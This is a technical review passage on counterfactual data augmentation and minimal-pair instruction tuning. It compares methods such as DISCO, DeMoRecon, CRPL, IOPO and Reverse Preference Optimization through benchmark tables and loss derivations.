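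Joshi and He (2021) found in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that counterfactual edits could do harm. In their example, the premise describes two children eating pizza and the hypothesis says that the two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis makes it contradict the premise. But "two" appears in both versions, with different labels, so the pair also teaches the model that the number doesn't matter. The model may then miss a contradiction created by changing "two" to "three".

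The mechanism that removes the false cue "horror" can therefore also remove a real cue. Joshi and He proved that, in a simple linear model, editing only some of the relevant features can be worse than not editing at all.

To test this on SNLI, they trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edited versions, using one kind of edit at a time. They trained the comparison model on 1,400 unedited pairs. The table gives accuracy on three kinds of edited test examples.

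| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Edits that replace phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions and deletions but lowered it on the other four kinds of edit tested, most of all on negation. Training on phrase replacements, a much broader category, did little harm. The pattern was weaker on BoolQ, where training on word replacements improved accuracy on every kind of edit tested. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples in that experiment were edits, which may have limited any loss of accuracy.

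Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He used more kinds of edits without increasing the total amount of data. Collecting more data with the same mix of edits was less effective. On natural language inference, edited data beat ordinary data only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples.

Editing can also create shortcuts, because the words editors add may appear mostly with one label, while the words they leave alone appear with both. In SNLI, hypotheses containing words such as "not" were already mostly contradictions, and the edits made this imbalance worse. On a test where a negation word was present but irrelevant, RoBERTa scored 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs and 49.6% after training on the augmented data.

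Gardner, Merrill and colleagues worked out when edits remove such cues in *Competency Problems* (2021). Under strong independence assumptions, the edits that affect any given word should change the label about half the time. Real edits cannot fully meet those assumptions, but the data fits the general idea. For a typical word in the edited BoolQ questions, the answer had changed 43% of the time, and most single-word cues had disappeared. The edits to film reviews always changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many cues as the originals. These results favor mixing counterfactual perturbations with edits that leave the answer unchanged.

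### What later methods changed

Language models let researchers produce more edits, and more varied ones. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) searched a large collection of text for passages with the opposite label and gave words from them to GPT-3 to use in its edits. A model trained on long film reviews scored 84.6% on a set of short ones. Adding human edits raised this to 88.2%, and adding *CORE*'s edits raised it to 90.8%. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger edits and also improved sentiment classification, both on the original kind of text and on other kinds.

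In *DISCO*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) gave the best answer to the negative SNLI result. They removed one phrase at a time from a premise and asked GPT-3 to fill the gap so that a chosen new label would apply. They then used a separate inference model to filter out edits that had not made the new label sufficiently more likely. About 83% of the remaining edits had the intended label, roughly the same as for human edits. The GPT-3 edits were also far more varied, with a Self-BLEU score (a measure of how much texts in a set resemble one another) of 0.23, compared with 0.79 for human edits.

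RoBERTa did better on all ten of the main tests in *DISCO* when trained on 75,000 of the paper's examples than on 100,000 ordinary SNLI pairs. The gains were largest, up to 8.2 points, on tests designed to expose shortcuts, but were only 1.2 and 0.4 points on two difficult subsets of MNLI. RoBERTa also got both versions right in 66.5% of human-edited pairs, up from 59.1%.

This shows that training on edited data can work better than training on a larger amount of ordinary data, but the edits may not explain the whole improvement. Chen and colleagues started from SNLI examples that were ambiguous to models, while the ordinary pairs were a random sample. The filter also passed on some of a stronger model's knowledge.

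Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model*, trained the editing model itself. They used DPO to make Qwen2.5 more likely to produce edits that changed the label. On one of the two MNLI test sets, RoBERTa's F1 score was 87.3 without edited data, 86.9 with human edits, and 89.4 with Qwen2.5's edits. The comparison is not entirely fair to the human edits, because there are few of them relative to MNLI's 393,000 training pairs. The researchers also did not test whether adding the same amount of ordinary data would have helped as much.

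Automatic editing does not always produce useful data. *Macro* (2026) reports that edits from one weaker method lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2% on two multilingual classification datasets.

### Which objections apply to instructions

All the training results come from classification, mostly with two or three labels. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes the same limit in *DISCO*, which was tested only on natural language inference. An edited instruction usually needs a new response, which may be hundreds of words long, so the objections don't all apply equally well to instruction tuning.

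The objection about cost is much weaker now that a model can cheaply edit instructions or write new ones. A person or an automated system still has to check the responses.

Lack of variety is a smaller problem for minimal pairs of instructions than for pairs of nearly identical SNLI examples, because the two responses in a minimal pair may have little wording in common. However, 10,000 instructions arranged in minimal pairs still cover only about half as many subjects as 10,000 unrelated instructions, so a fair test has to compare minimal pairs with an equal amount of ordinary instruction data.

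The finding about narrow edits probably matters most. If every edit changes a length limit or a tone, training doesn't teach a model to respond to a change in audience or file format. It may even make the model less responsive to audience and format, because these stay the same while the correct response changes. Pyatkin and colleagues found that models did well on IFEval's 25 constraint types without becoming equally good at others, which suggests that instruction following can be similarly narrow.

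Edited instructions can also contain new shortcuts. If the word "instead" appears only in edited instructions, a model could learn to react to that word rather than to the constraint that follows it. And if every change of wording in the data calls for a different response, a model may start responding differently to paraphrases. According to Joshi and He, edits that keep the label make models less oversensitive, while edits that change it make them less undersensitive.

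How the results apply to stronger models is less clear. In Joshi and He's tests on MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with augmented data and 59.7% with ordinary data, while the better-trained RoBERTa scored 70.0% with augmented data and 73.8% with ordinary data. Joshi and He suggest that a stronger model can already learn from ordinary data what the edits would have taught it. Current models are far stronger than RoBERTa but still miss some constraints, so they may have more to learn from minimal pairs.

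Classification also cannot be used to test what happens when a response satisfies both instructions, because each example has one correct label and changing it always makes the old answer wrong. These experiments therefore tested only the disjoint case. They don't show whether training helps when one response set contains or partly overlaps the other.

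## How are perturbed instructions and their responses made?

Researchers usually have a strong language model write both the edited instruction and the response to it for a minimal pair. Determining which responses the edit has made wrong is harder. DeMoRecon (2024) assumes that the old response no longer fits the edited instruction. Cross-Relational Preference Learning (CRPL, 2026) aims for a chosen relation between the two response sets and checks the responses with small programs.

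### Splitting, changing and rebuilding an instruction

The polite-to-casual edit comes from DeMoRecon, which *Enhancing and Assessing Instruction-Following with Fine-Grained Instruction Variants* introduced. The name is short for "decompose, modify, reconstruct", and GPT-4 performs each step. The researchers took their starting instructions, or seeds, from a dataset made with Evol-Instruct, a method in which a model rewrites simple instructions into harder ones. They sampled 2,000 and kept the 1,773 that remained after GPT-4 discarded those lacking necessary information, such as a request to summarize a missing passage.

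In the full version of the leave request, the user also mentions having to pick up a son. GPT-4 lists this as a background fact and splits the rest into five sub-instructions:

- write a short text message
- address it to the user's supervisor
- ask for leave
- be polite
- use no more than 20 words.

The last item is slightly inaccurate. The user asked for a message "in 20 words", but GPT-4's version also allows shorter ones, so the set of acceptable responses is larger even before any edits.

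Next, GPT-4 changes one sub-instruction and leaves the others alone. The new sub-instruction must either contradict the old one or be a parallel requirement. For example, changing "be polite" to "be casual" is a contradiction, while a parallel change might be to address the message to a coworker. GPT-4 does this for each sub-instruction in turn, so the leave request can produce five variants.

GPT-4 then revises the original text only where the change requires it, which in this case means replacing one word. If it wrote a new instruction from the list of sub-instructions, the wording would probably differ throughout, and the two instructions would no longer be a minimal pair. To save money, the researchers combined the changing and rebuilding steps in one prompt, which also let GPT-4 answer "INVALID" when an edit made no sense. The process cost about $500.

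### A fresh response or a revised one

The researchers collected responses to the edited instructions in two ways, which gave them two training sets. For FGIV-A, GPT-4 answered each edited instruction directly. For FGIV-R, it also saw the original instruction and response, and changed only the parts of the response that no longer fit. (FGIV stands for "fine-grained instruction variants".)

Suppose the original response is the polite message to Dr. Lee, which asks for Friday off for a family matter. A fresh casual response might be the earlier "Hey Lee, okay if I skip Friday?", which goes on to promise to catch up on Monday. It differs from the polite message in content as well as tone, so a model could learn that casual messages should include a promise. A revised response might be "Hey Lee, okay if I take Friday off for a family thing? Thanks a ton for even thinking about it!", which differs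 from the polite message in little except tone.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SPaR*, tested how much such unrelated differences matter. In one task, a model had to write a letter a given number of times, in upper or lower case. The rejected responses were always in lower case. When the preferred responses were in upper case, the model quickly learned to write capitals, but it got the task right less often than when both responses were in lower case. In another task, the model had to start and end a story with given sentences. Training on pairs of different stories made it less accurate than before training. Its accuracy improved when the preferred response was the rejected story with the missing sentence restored.

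These tasks were artificial. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) made a broader comparison on 32,000 general prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the rejected responses. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred ones, either by revising Llama's responses or by answering the prompts afresh. The table shows the change in Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, at the best point in training. APO-zero is a variant of DPO that explicitly raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the rejected response's.

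| Training loss | Revised responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, preferred response only | +0.65 | +2.45 |
| DPO | +0.55 | −5.00 |
| APO-zero | +7.65 | −1.70 |

Revision helped when training compared the two responses, because most of the differences were then relevant, but answers written from scratch worked better when the model only imitated the preferred response. Both experiments compared two responses to the same instruction, so they support the reasoning behind FGIV-R but don't test minimal pairs directly.

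Revised responses are also less accurate than fresh ones. On the FGIV test instructions, 95.0% of GPT-4's fresh responses passed, compared with 91.0% of its revised ones, with GPT-4 itself as the judge. Some revisions probably keep parts of the old response that should have changed.

### What the FGIV experiments found

The researchers set aside 170 seeds with four sub-instructions each and used their 680 variants as a test set, FGIV-Eval. The other 1,603 seeds and their variants supplied the training data. For each training pair, the researchers took two instructions from the same family and marked the response to one as preferred and the response to the other as rejected. They kept at most five pairs per seed, which gave 6,445 pairs in each training set.

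Many of these pairs differ in two sub-instructions instead of one, because they join two variants of a seed rather than a variant and the seed itself. If a seed has five variants, this is true of 20 of the 30 possible pairings. DeMoRecon also does not check whether a rejected response breaks the instruction it is paired with.

The researchers trained six chat models with DPO and the supervised loss together. As a control, they trained the same models on only the seeds and GPT-4's responses to them. The table shows the percentage of test instructions that each model followed.

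| Model | Before training | Seeds only | FGIV-A | FGIV-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.7 | 56.3 | 60.3 | 60.4 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 61.9 | 71.0 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.4 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 71.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 58.8 | 62.6 | 64.4 | 65.2 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 73.5 | 72.1 | 79.3 | 81.6 |
| Orion 14B | 56.6 | 62.2 | 68.8 | 68.4 |

On average, FGIV-R raised scores by 7.9 points, but training on the seeds alone raised them by 3.4, so over two-fifths of the gain required no edited instructions. The rest may not all come from the edits, because the control used less data and no DPO. DPO seems to be the smaller factor, since Llama 2 7B scored about 59 when trained on the FGIV data with only the supervised loss, compared with 56.3 for the seeds and about 60 for the full method. The researchers did not train a model on an equal number of unrelated instructions, so we can't tell from the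 results whether minimal pairs are better than more data.

FGIV-R beat FGIV-A on four of the six models, and its average across all six was 0.8 points higher. For Llama 2 7B, the difference is one test instruction. This is weak evidence for revised responses, although they might have done better if they had been as accurate as the fresh ones.

Some scores did not improve, and some fell. Qwen1.5 7B did slightly worse on FGIV-Eval with FGIV-R than with the seeds alone. Its FollowBench score fell from 53.0 to 51.4 with FGIV-A. On InfoBench, which breaks complex instructions into simpler questions, no model gained more than 3.6 points over its original score.

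GPT-4 wrote the edits and the responses and also judged the results on FGIV-Eval, so a model might have scored higher there for imitating GPT-4's style. The judging prompt was also lenient, requiring only that a response "attempts to address" all the instructions. IFEval is a better check because programs score the responses. FGIV-R raised the IFEval scores of all six models by 3.3 to 12.2 points, and every model also did better with it than with the seeds alone. GPT-4's bias toward its own style therefore can't explain all of the improvement, though the doubts about the control still apply.

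The researchers also paired each edited instruction with its own response and with the responses to the other variants of the same seed, then asked models whether each response fit. Qwen1.5 14B scored 70.9 before training, 73.5 after supervised training on the revised responses, and 86.8 when DPO was added. Three-quarters of the responses did not fit, so always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time. Still, the gain from adding DPO suggests that models learn something about compliance from rejected responses that they do not learn from good examples alone.

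### Aiming for a relation between response sets

*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* starts similarly, using DeepSeek V3.1 to split an instruction into its constraints. It keeps only those that a program can check, such as the 20-word limit in the leave request.

DeepSeek then edits one constraint at a time, aiming for a new response set that contains the old one, falls inside it, partly overlaps it or shares nothing with it. For example, changing "at least 2" to "at least 5" gives a smaller set inside the old one, while changing "less than 10" to "at least 7" gives a partial overlap.

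Some constraints can't be edited to produce every relation. "Exactly 10 words" can't be changed into another word count that partly overlaps it, so DeepSeek is prompted to reply that no suitable edit exists. When an exact constraint can't be made stricter, DeepSeek may keep it and add another. For example, it may keep a requirement to respond in English and add one to use only lowercase letters.

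Next, CRPL collects responses from each region of the two sets. Suppose the original instruction asks for fewer than 10 sentences and the edited one for at least 7. The regions give four preference pairs:

| Instruction | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 sentences | 4 sentences | 12 sentences |
| Fewer than 10 sentences | 8 sentences | 12 sentences |
| At least 7 sentences | 12 sentences | 4 sentences |
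| At least 7 sentences | 8 sentences | 4 sentences |

Changing the instruction swaps which of the 4-sentence and 12-sentence responses is correct, which is the contrast DeMoRecon aims for. The 8-sentence response is correct under both instructions and is never rejected. DeMoRecon could have marked it wrong just because it was written for the other instruction.

When every response that satisfies one instruction also satisfies the other, the pair can supply a rejected response only for the stricter instruction. For example, a response with three examples breaks "at least 5 examples" but satisfies "at least 2". A rejected response for the looser instruction would have to break both.

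### Checking one constraint at a time

To determine which region a response belongs to, CRPL has a language model write a separate Python function for each constraint. The model also writes six test cases for each function. The function must run and pass more than 80% of these cases (at least five of six), or the model rewrites it. A response counts as correct only if it passes the functions for all constraints.

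The researchers compared this method with two simpler ones, a single program for the whole instruction and a judge model. They tested the methods on responses to 108 IFEval prompts, using the verdicts of IFEval's official programs as the ground truth. By those verdicts, 81 responses were correct and 27 were wrong.

| Method | Correct responses rejected | Wrong responses accepted | IFEval score after training |
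|---|---|---|---|
| One program per constraint | 15 | 0 | 85.4 |
| One program per instruction | 34 | 0 | 84.0 |
| Judge model | 29 | 4 | 80.8 |

The last column shows how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored after training on data checked by each method. Separate programs were clearly more accurate checkers than the single program, but the model trained on their data scored only 1.4 points higher, a difference of between one and two of the 108 test prompts. Training on the judge's data gave the lowest score, perhaps because the judge accepted some wrong responses as preferred ones.

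Even the best method rejected 15 of the 81 correct responses. CRPL uses failed checks to choose rejected responses, so a faulty function can label a correct response as wrong, whereas discarding failed responses would only waste data. The test cases offer limited protection, because a model that misreads a constraint may make the same mistake in both the function and its tests.

### How well CRPL's gains transfer

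CRPL's most striking result is on IFEval, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 71.2% to 90.7%. But the model was trained on 433 IFEval prompts and tested on 108 others, so it had already been trained on the same kinds of constraint in the same style of prompt. The researchers also trained models on 2,000 prompts from IFBench's training portion. The table shows the share of instructions followed in full, with DPO as the training method. AutoIF is an earlier method in which a model writes both instructions and the programs to check them.

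| Model and training | IFEval | IFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 71.2 | 26.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AutoIF | 74.1 | 31.3 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CRPL on IFEval prompts | 90.7 | 32.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CRPL on IFBench prompts | 82.2 | 34.9 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 80.6 | 22.5 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AutoIF | 84.3 | 35.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRPL on IFEval prompts | 88.0 | 36.4 | 55.1 |
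| Llama 3.1 8B, CRPL on IFBench prompts | 88.7 | 34.4 | 57.2 |

Training on IFEval prompts also raised scores on other benchmarks, but usually by less. Qwen gained 19.5 points on IFEval, 5.5 on IFBench and 4.5 on FollowBench. Llama was an exception, gaining 13.9 points on IFBench and 7.4 on IFEval. Still, CRPL trained on these prompts beat AutoIF on IFBench by only 0.7 points for each model, or about two of the 294 test instructions. The FollowBench gains are more encouraging because that benchmark includes constraints that programs can't check.

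The Qwen model that scored 90.7% on the original IFEval prompts scored between 62.5% and 68.8% on slightly edited versions, depending on the relation. This was better than the untrained model's 50.0% to 58.8%, but the average gap between original and edited prompts grew from about 18 points to 24 after training. Some edits make an instruction harder, which would explain part of the gap, but the increase suggests that some of what the model learned was specific to IFEval's own prompts.

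Training also helped stronger models less. Qwen3-8B started at 89.4% on IFEval and scored 89.1% after training on IFEval prompts, though it rose from 25.6% to 29.6% on IFBench. Much of Qwen2.5's large gain depended on having DeepSeek write the responses. When Qwen2.5 wrote them itself, its IFEval score reached only 76.9%.

The researchers then removed one relation at a time from Qwen2.5's training data. The model's IFEval score fell from 90.7% to 82.9% without disjoint edits, and to between 84.3% and 85.9% without one of the other relations. In a separate run using only partial overlaps, removing any one of the four kinds of preference pair lowered the score by 2 to 4 points. All the relations appear to help, but the test is too small to rank them, since a single prompt changes the score by almost a full point. The test prompts also came from IFEval, so the experiment doesn't show which relations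 matter for transfer.

### When an edit goes wrong

An error in the edited instruction can spoil every pair made from it. The table lists the main errors, with a check for each.

| Error | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The request becomes impossible | A 20-word message must now include a 30-word quotation | Look for contradictions, and drop the instruction if no response passes |
| The edit changes nothing | "Use fewer than 200 words" is added to a request for 20 | Look for a response that satisfies only one of the two instructions |
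| The old response still fits | "Mention Friday" is added, but the reply already mentions it | Test the old response against the new instruction |
| The new response misses the change | A reply stays polite when the instruction says "casual" | Test the new response against every constraint |
| The edit has two readings | "Be brief" replaces a limit of 150 to 200 words | Have someone review the wording |

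Models are fairly good at finding contradictions when asked to look for them. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added conflicting constraints to 100 detailed instructions. In tests that mixed instructions with and without a conflict, DeepSeek-R1 reached an average F1 score of 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.3%. Conflicts between different types of constraint were harder to find. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% when both constraints were of the same type, such as two length limits, and 74.6% when the types differed.

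Models often don't point out a conflict unless asked. When an instruction contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o simply answered 97.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the problem in only 45% of cases. Developers therefore can't rely on the model that writes the responses to flag impossible requests, and need a separate check. *ImpRIF* (2026) prompts a model to choose the largest set of constraints that don't contradict one another. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) doesn't need a judge, because it works out what the constraints already chosen allow and rejects any new constraint that can't be met within those limits. This works for constraints such as word counts and required keywords, but not for tone.

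Testing responses also removes impossible requests, since no response to them can pass. But it may also remove difficult but possible requests if the model doesn't produce a passing response in a few attempts. The remaining data would then be skewed toward constraints the model already handles well.

An unreliable judge can also make tests of the old response go wrong. In IOPO, Zhang and colleagues' method for training on pairs of instructions, Qwen2-72B sees the old response while writing new constraints, so that it can rule that response out. The same model then scores the new response, keeps it only if the score is perfect, and checks all four combinations of instruction and response. This covers more errors than DeMoRecon's "INVALID" option, but Qwen2-72B is checking its own work. Such a check is especially important for MuSC, which edits instructions by deleting constraints, because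 a response to the shorter instruction may happen to satisfy the longer one.

In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead start from a response and reverse the constraints it breaks. For example, if a response exceeds a 200-word limit, they change the instruction to ask for at least 200 words, which the response satisfies. With ordinary pairs drawn from five sampled responses, the preferred response was at least as good as the rejected one on every constraint in only 63% of pairs. For instructions with five or more constraints, the preferred response met all of them in only 23% of pairs. Reversal raises both figures to 100% by design, as long as the judge, GPT-4o-mini, has correctly identified the broken constraints.

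On SysBench, which tests whether a model follows standing instructions throughout a conversation, Llama 3.1 8B fully followed 71.3% of instructions after training on the reversed data, compared with 66.7% after ordinary DPO. However, some constraints have no usable opposite, and Huang and colleagues report that the model used to reverse constraints occasionally makes mistakes.

Ambiguous edits are the hardest to catch automatically, because a judge may consider only one reading. In one FGIV test case, the instruction was to contradict a sentence about having a cat, which could mean changing the animal or denying that there was one. GPT-4 and the original Llama 2 7B changed the animal, while the trained Llama denied that there was a cat. GPT-4 then graded all three responses as failures, including its own.

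## How does training use two nearly identical instructions?

A minimal pair supplies two instructions and a correct response to each, but the training loss determines whether a model learns to tell the instructions apart. If the model is trained only to prefer the polite reply for the "polite" instruction, it can do well by favoring polite replies everywhere. That strategy fails if the model is also trained to prefer the casual reply for the "casual" instruction.

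### One direction or two

Let $x_1$ be the request for 20 polite words and $x_2$ the request for 20 casual words, with $y_1$ the polite reply and $y_2$ the casual one. Write $a_{ij}$ for the scaled log-ratio of response $y_j$ given instruction $x_i$, the quantity that the DPO loss compares:

$$a_{ij} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x_i)}$$

It starts at 0, rises when training makes the response more likely and falls when training makes it less likely. The two instructions and two responses give four values:

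| | Polite reply $y_1$ | Casual reply $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Polite instruction $x_1$ | $a_{11}$ (match) | $a_{12}$ (mismatch) |
| Casual instruction $x_2$ | $a_{21}$ (mismatch) | $a_{22}$ (match) |

DPO on the polite instruction alone has the loss $-\log\sigma(a_{11} - a_{12})$, which doesn't include the casual instruction. If training makes the polite reply more likely under both instructions, this loss falls just as far as if the model had learned what the word "polite" requires.

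The other direction adds $-\log\sigma(a_{22} - a_{21})$. Suppose training changes the model in the same way under both instructions, so that $a_{11} = a_{21}$ and $a_{12} = a_{22}$. If $d = a_{11} - a_{12}$, then $a_{22} - a_{21} = -d$, and the total loss is $-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$. This is smallest at $d = 0$, where it equals its value before training, $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$, so the model cannot lower the loss by preferring one reply equally under both instructions.

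| Effect of training | $a_{11}$ | $a_{12}$ | $a_{21}$ | $a_{22}$ | Loss under $x_1$ | Loss under $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Favors the polite reply everywhere | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Favors the reply that fits | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

These values measure changes from the reference model. A model that could already distinguish "polite" from "casual" may still do so after one-directional training, but the training does not reward it for distinguishing them better and may make it more polite regardless of the instruction.

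A varied dataset offers some protection against learning a general preference for politeness, because that preference will fail on examples that ask for casual messages. But the model could tell casual requests from polite ones by topic or some other cue, whereas those cues stay the same in a minimal pair. The FGIV data probably gets only part of this benefit, because DeMoRecon keeps so few of the possible pairings that most pairs probably lack their mirror image.

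### Evidence from image models

Models that answer questions about pictures make it possible to test directly whether DPO can ignore part of its input. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, which tests whether answers about pictures contain invented details.

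To make the model use the image, the researchers added a comparison that keeps the question and the preferred response but replaces the image with a random crop. In the notation above, with images in place of instructions, its loss is $-\log\sigma(a_{11} - a_{21})$. Because the two inputs differ, the normalizing term $Z$ does not cancel, and the loss omits it. This comparison therefore does not follow from the Bradley–Terry model the way DPO does.

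The full method raised Bunny's score from 2.28 with DPO to 2.96, on a scale from 0 to 6, and reduced the share of answers with invented details from 56% to 42%. Some of that gain may come from another added term, which keeps the preferred response from becoming less likely. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained with DPO could ignore other kinds of input in the same way. This could plausibly happen with instructions, although a language model may be less likely to ignore text than a picture.

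### Combining the four values in one loss

Researchers had also tried comparing responses across different text instructions. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collected preferences between whole instruction-response pairs and trained models to give the preferred pair a higher joint probability. Their method's win rate was 5.2 percentage points higher than DPO's on summarization and 3.3 points higher on open-ended dialogue.

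IOPO, short for Input-Output Preference Optimization, applies the idea to instructions that differ in only some of their constraints. Zhang and colleagues put the two matched combinations in one group and the two mismatched combinations in another, then add up the rewards in each group. Write $r_{ij}$ for the reward of response $y_j$ under instruction $x_i$. The Bradley–Terry probability that the matched group wins is

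$$\frac{e^{r_{11}+r_{22}}}{e^{r_{11}+r_{22}} + e^{r_{12}+r_{21}}} = \sigma(r_{11} + r_{22} - r_{12} - r_{21})$$

As in DPO, each reward equals $a_{ij} + \beta\log Z(x_i)$. Each instruction appears once in each group, so both normalizing terms cancel, leaving

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IOPO}} = -\log\sigma(a_{11} + a_{22} - a_{12} - a_{21})$$

A general preference for the polite reply adds the same amount to $a_{11}$ and $a_{21}$, which appear with opposite signs, so it cancels too. In the numerical example, the IOPO loss is 0.69 for the model that favors the polite reply everywhere, the same as before training, and 0.02 for the model that favors the fitting reply.

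The IOPO loss cancels a general preference for one reply but does not penalize it. Suppose $a_{11} - a_{12} = 5$ and $a_{22} - a_{21} = -1$, so that training has moved the model toward the polite reply even when the instruction says "casual". The IOPO loss is still only 0.02, because the large positive difference outweighs the negative one. Two separate DPO losses would be 0.01 for the polite instruction and 1.31 for the casual one, so training would continue to correct the casual case.

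### What the IOPO experiments tested

Zhang and colleagues write the loss in a longer form that appears to have two distinct parts. The "output" part compares responses under the same instruction, and the "input" part compares instructions for the same response:

$$\text{output: } (a_{11}-a_{12}) + (a_{22}-a_{21}) \qquad \text{input: } (a_{11}-a_{21}) + (a_{22}-a_{12})$$

Both add up to $a_{11} + a_{22} - a_{12} - a_{21}$. Deleting either part would therefore leave the same loss, apart from its scale.

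The paper nevertheless reports results "without input preference" and "without output preference". According to its footnotes, the version without input preference splits the output part into two separate losses, $-\log\sigma(a_{11}-a_{12})$ and $-\log\sigma(a_{22}-a_{21})$, which is ordinary DPO in both directions. The version without output preference splits the input part in the same way. The experiment therefore tests whether combining the comparisons in one loss helps. It can't show how much information about the instruction helps, because every version uses that information.

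The table shows the percentage of instructions followed in full on three benchmarks. The researchers created one of these, TRACE, and its column covers the instructions that have several constraints.

| Model and training | TRACE | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, before training | 54.5 | 51.6 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2 7B, supervised | 56.1 | 52.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2 7B, ordinary DPO | 67.2 | 52.7 | 45.1 |
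| Qwen2 7B, DPO in both directions | 67.1 | 56.7 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2 7B, separate input losses | 66.7 | 55.1 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2 7B, IOPO | 68.9 | 59.9 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 52.9 | 74.3 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 62.9 | 71.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary DPO | 69.2 | 71.5 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO in both directions | 69.0 | 77.9 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, separate input losses | 69.6 | 77.3 | 48.6 |
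| Llama 3.1 8B, IOPO | 70.7 | 78.2 | 49.9 |

Across all the paper's measures, IOPO beat supervised training by about 7 points and ordinary DPO by 2.5. Training in both directions accounts for a little under half of the gain over DPO, and the combined loss accounts for the rest. On IFEval, though, nearly all of Llama's gain came from using both directions, and the combined loss added only 0.3 points, or one or two of the 541 prompts. On TRACE, using both directions made almost no difference, and the combined loss added nearly 2 points.

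Neither share has a clear explanation. Ordinary DPO and two-directional DPO differed in data as well as direction. The rejected responses for ordinary DPO were deliberately poor answers that Qwen2-72B wrote to the same instruction, while those for two-directional DPO were good answers to a different instruction. The IOPO loss also differs in scale. When a model does equally well in both directions, it behaves like the two-directional DPO loss with $\beta$ doubled, but the researchers used the same $\beta$ of 0.1 throughout.

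A version of IOPO that needs less compute also casts doubt on whether canceling general preferences matters much. It keeps only half of the long formula, which gives the loss $-\log\sigma(2a_{11} - a_{12} - a_{21})$. A general preference for $y_1$ no longer cancels, so the model that favors the polite reply everywhere gets a loss of 0.13. Yet this version scored only 0.48 points below full IOPO on average and beat ordinary DPO by 2.03 points. Either general preferences were a minor problem in this data, or the variety of instructions already limited them.

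The full version needs twice as much memory as DPO because it processes four combinations instead of two. It took 34 hours to train, compared with 26 for DPO.

IOPO also depends on both mismatched responses being wrong. Qwen2-72B adds, deletes or revises constraints, chosen at random, but deletion alone can't make the old response wrong. A strict check would discard these cases, but any that remain train the model against a correct response. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* criticizes IOPO for covering only disjoint response sets, though the loss also works when the sets partly overlap, as long as neither response falls in the overlap. CRPL avoids the restriction by using separate two-directional pairs.

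### Rewriting the instruction to fit the response

IOPO needs a perfect response to each instruction, which is hard to get when there are many constraints. Reverse Preference Optimization can start from two imperfect responses because it reverses the constraints that a response breaks. Huang and colleagues apply this reversal to each response in turn, so every pair of responses produces two preference pairs.

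Suppose the instruction asks for a polite message of at most 20 words, and the model writes a polite message of 30 words and a casual one of 15. Each response breaks one constraint. Reversing the broken constraints gives these pairs:

| Rewritten instruction | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Polite, more than 20 words | Polite, 30 words | Casual, 15 words |
| Not polite, at most 20 words | Casual, 15 words | Polite, 30 words |

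Each response now fully satisfies one instruction and breaks both constraints in the other. As with two-directional DPO, a model that ranks the same response higher under both instructions gets one of the two pairs wrong.

The loss for the first pair is $-\log\sigma(a_{11} - a_{12} - \gamma g)$, where $g$ is the number of constraints on which the responses differ and $\gamma$ is 0.05. Here $g$ is 2, so $a_{11} - a_{12}$ must be 0.1 larger than in ordinary DPO to reach the same loss. This margin, $\gamma g$, is larger when the responses differ on more constraints.

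The margin explains only part of the improvement. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 62.5 on SysBench's three measures with ordinary DPO, 65.5 with reversal but no margin, and 67.1 with both. Having more pairs doesn't explain the improvement. DPO did no better with 20,000 pairs than with 5,000, while the reversed data kept most of its advantage when the researchers cut it to 5,000. If they cut it at random, most of the remaining pairs would have lost their reversed counterparts. That would suggest that a fully correct preferred response matters more here than training in both directions.

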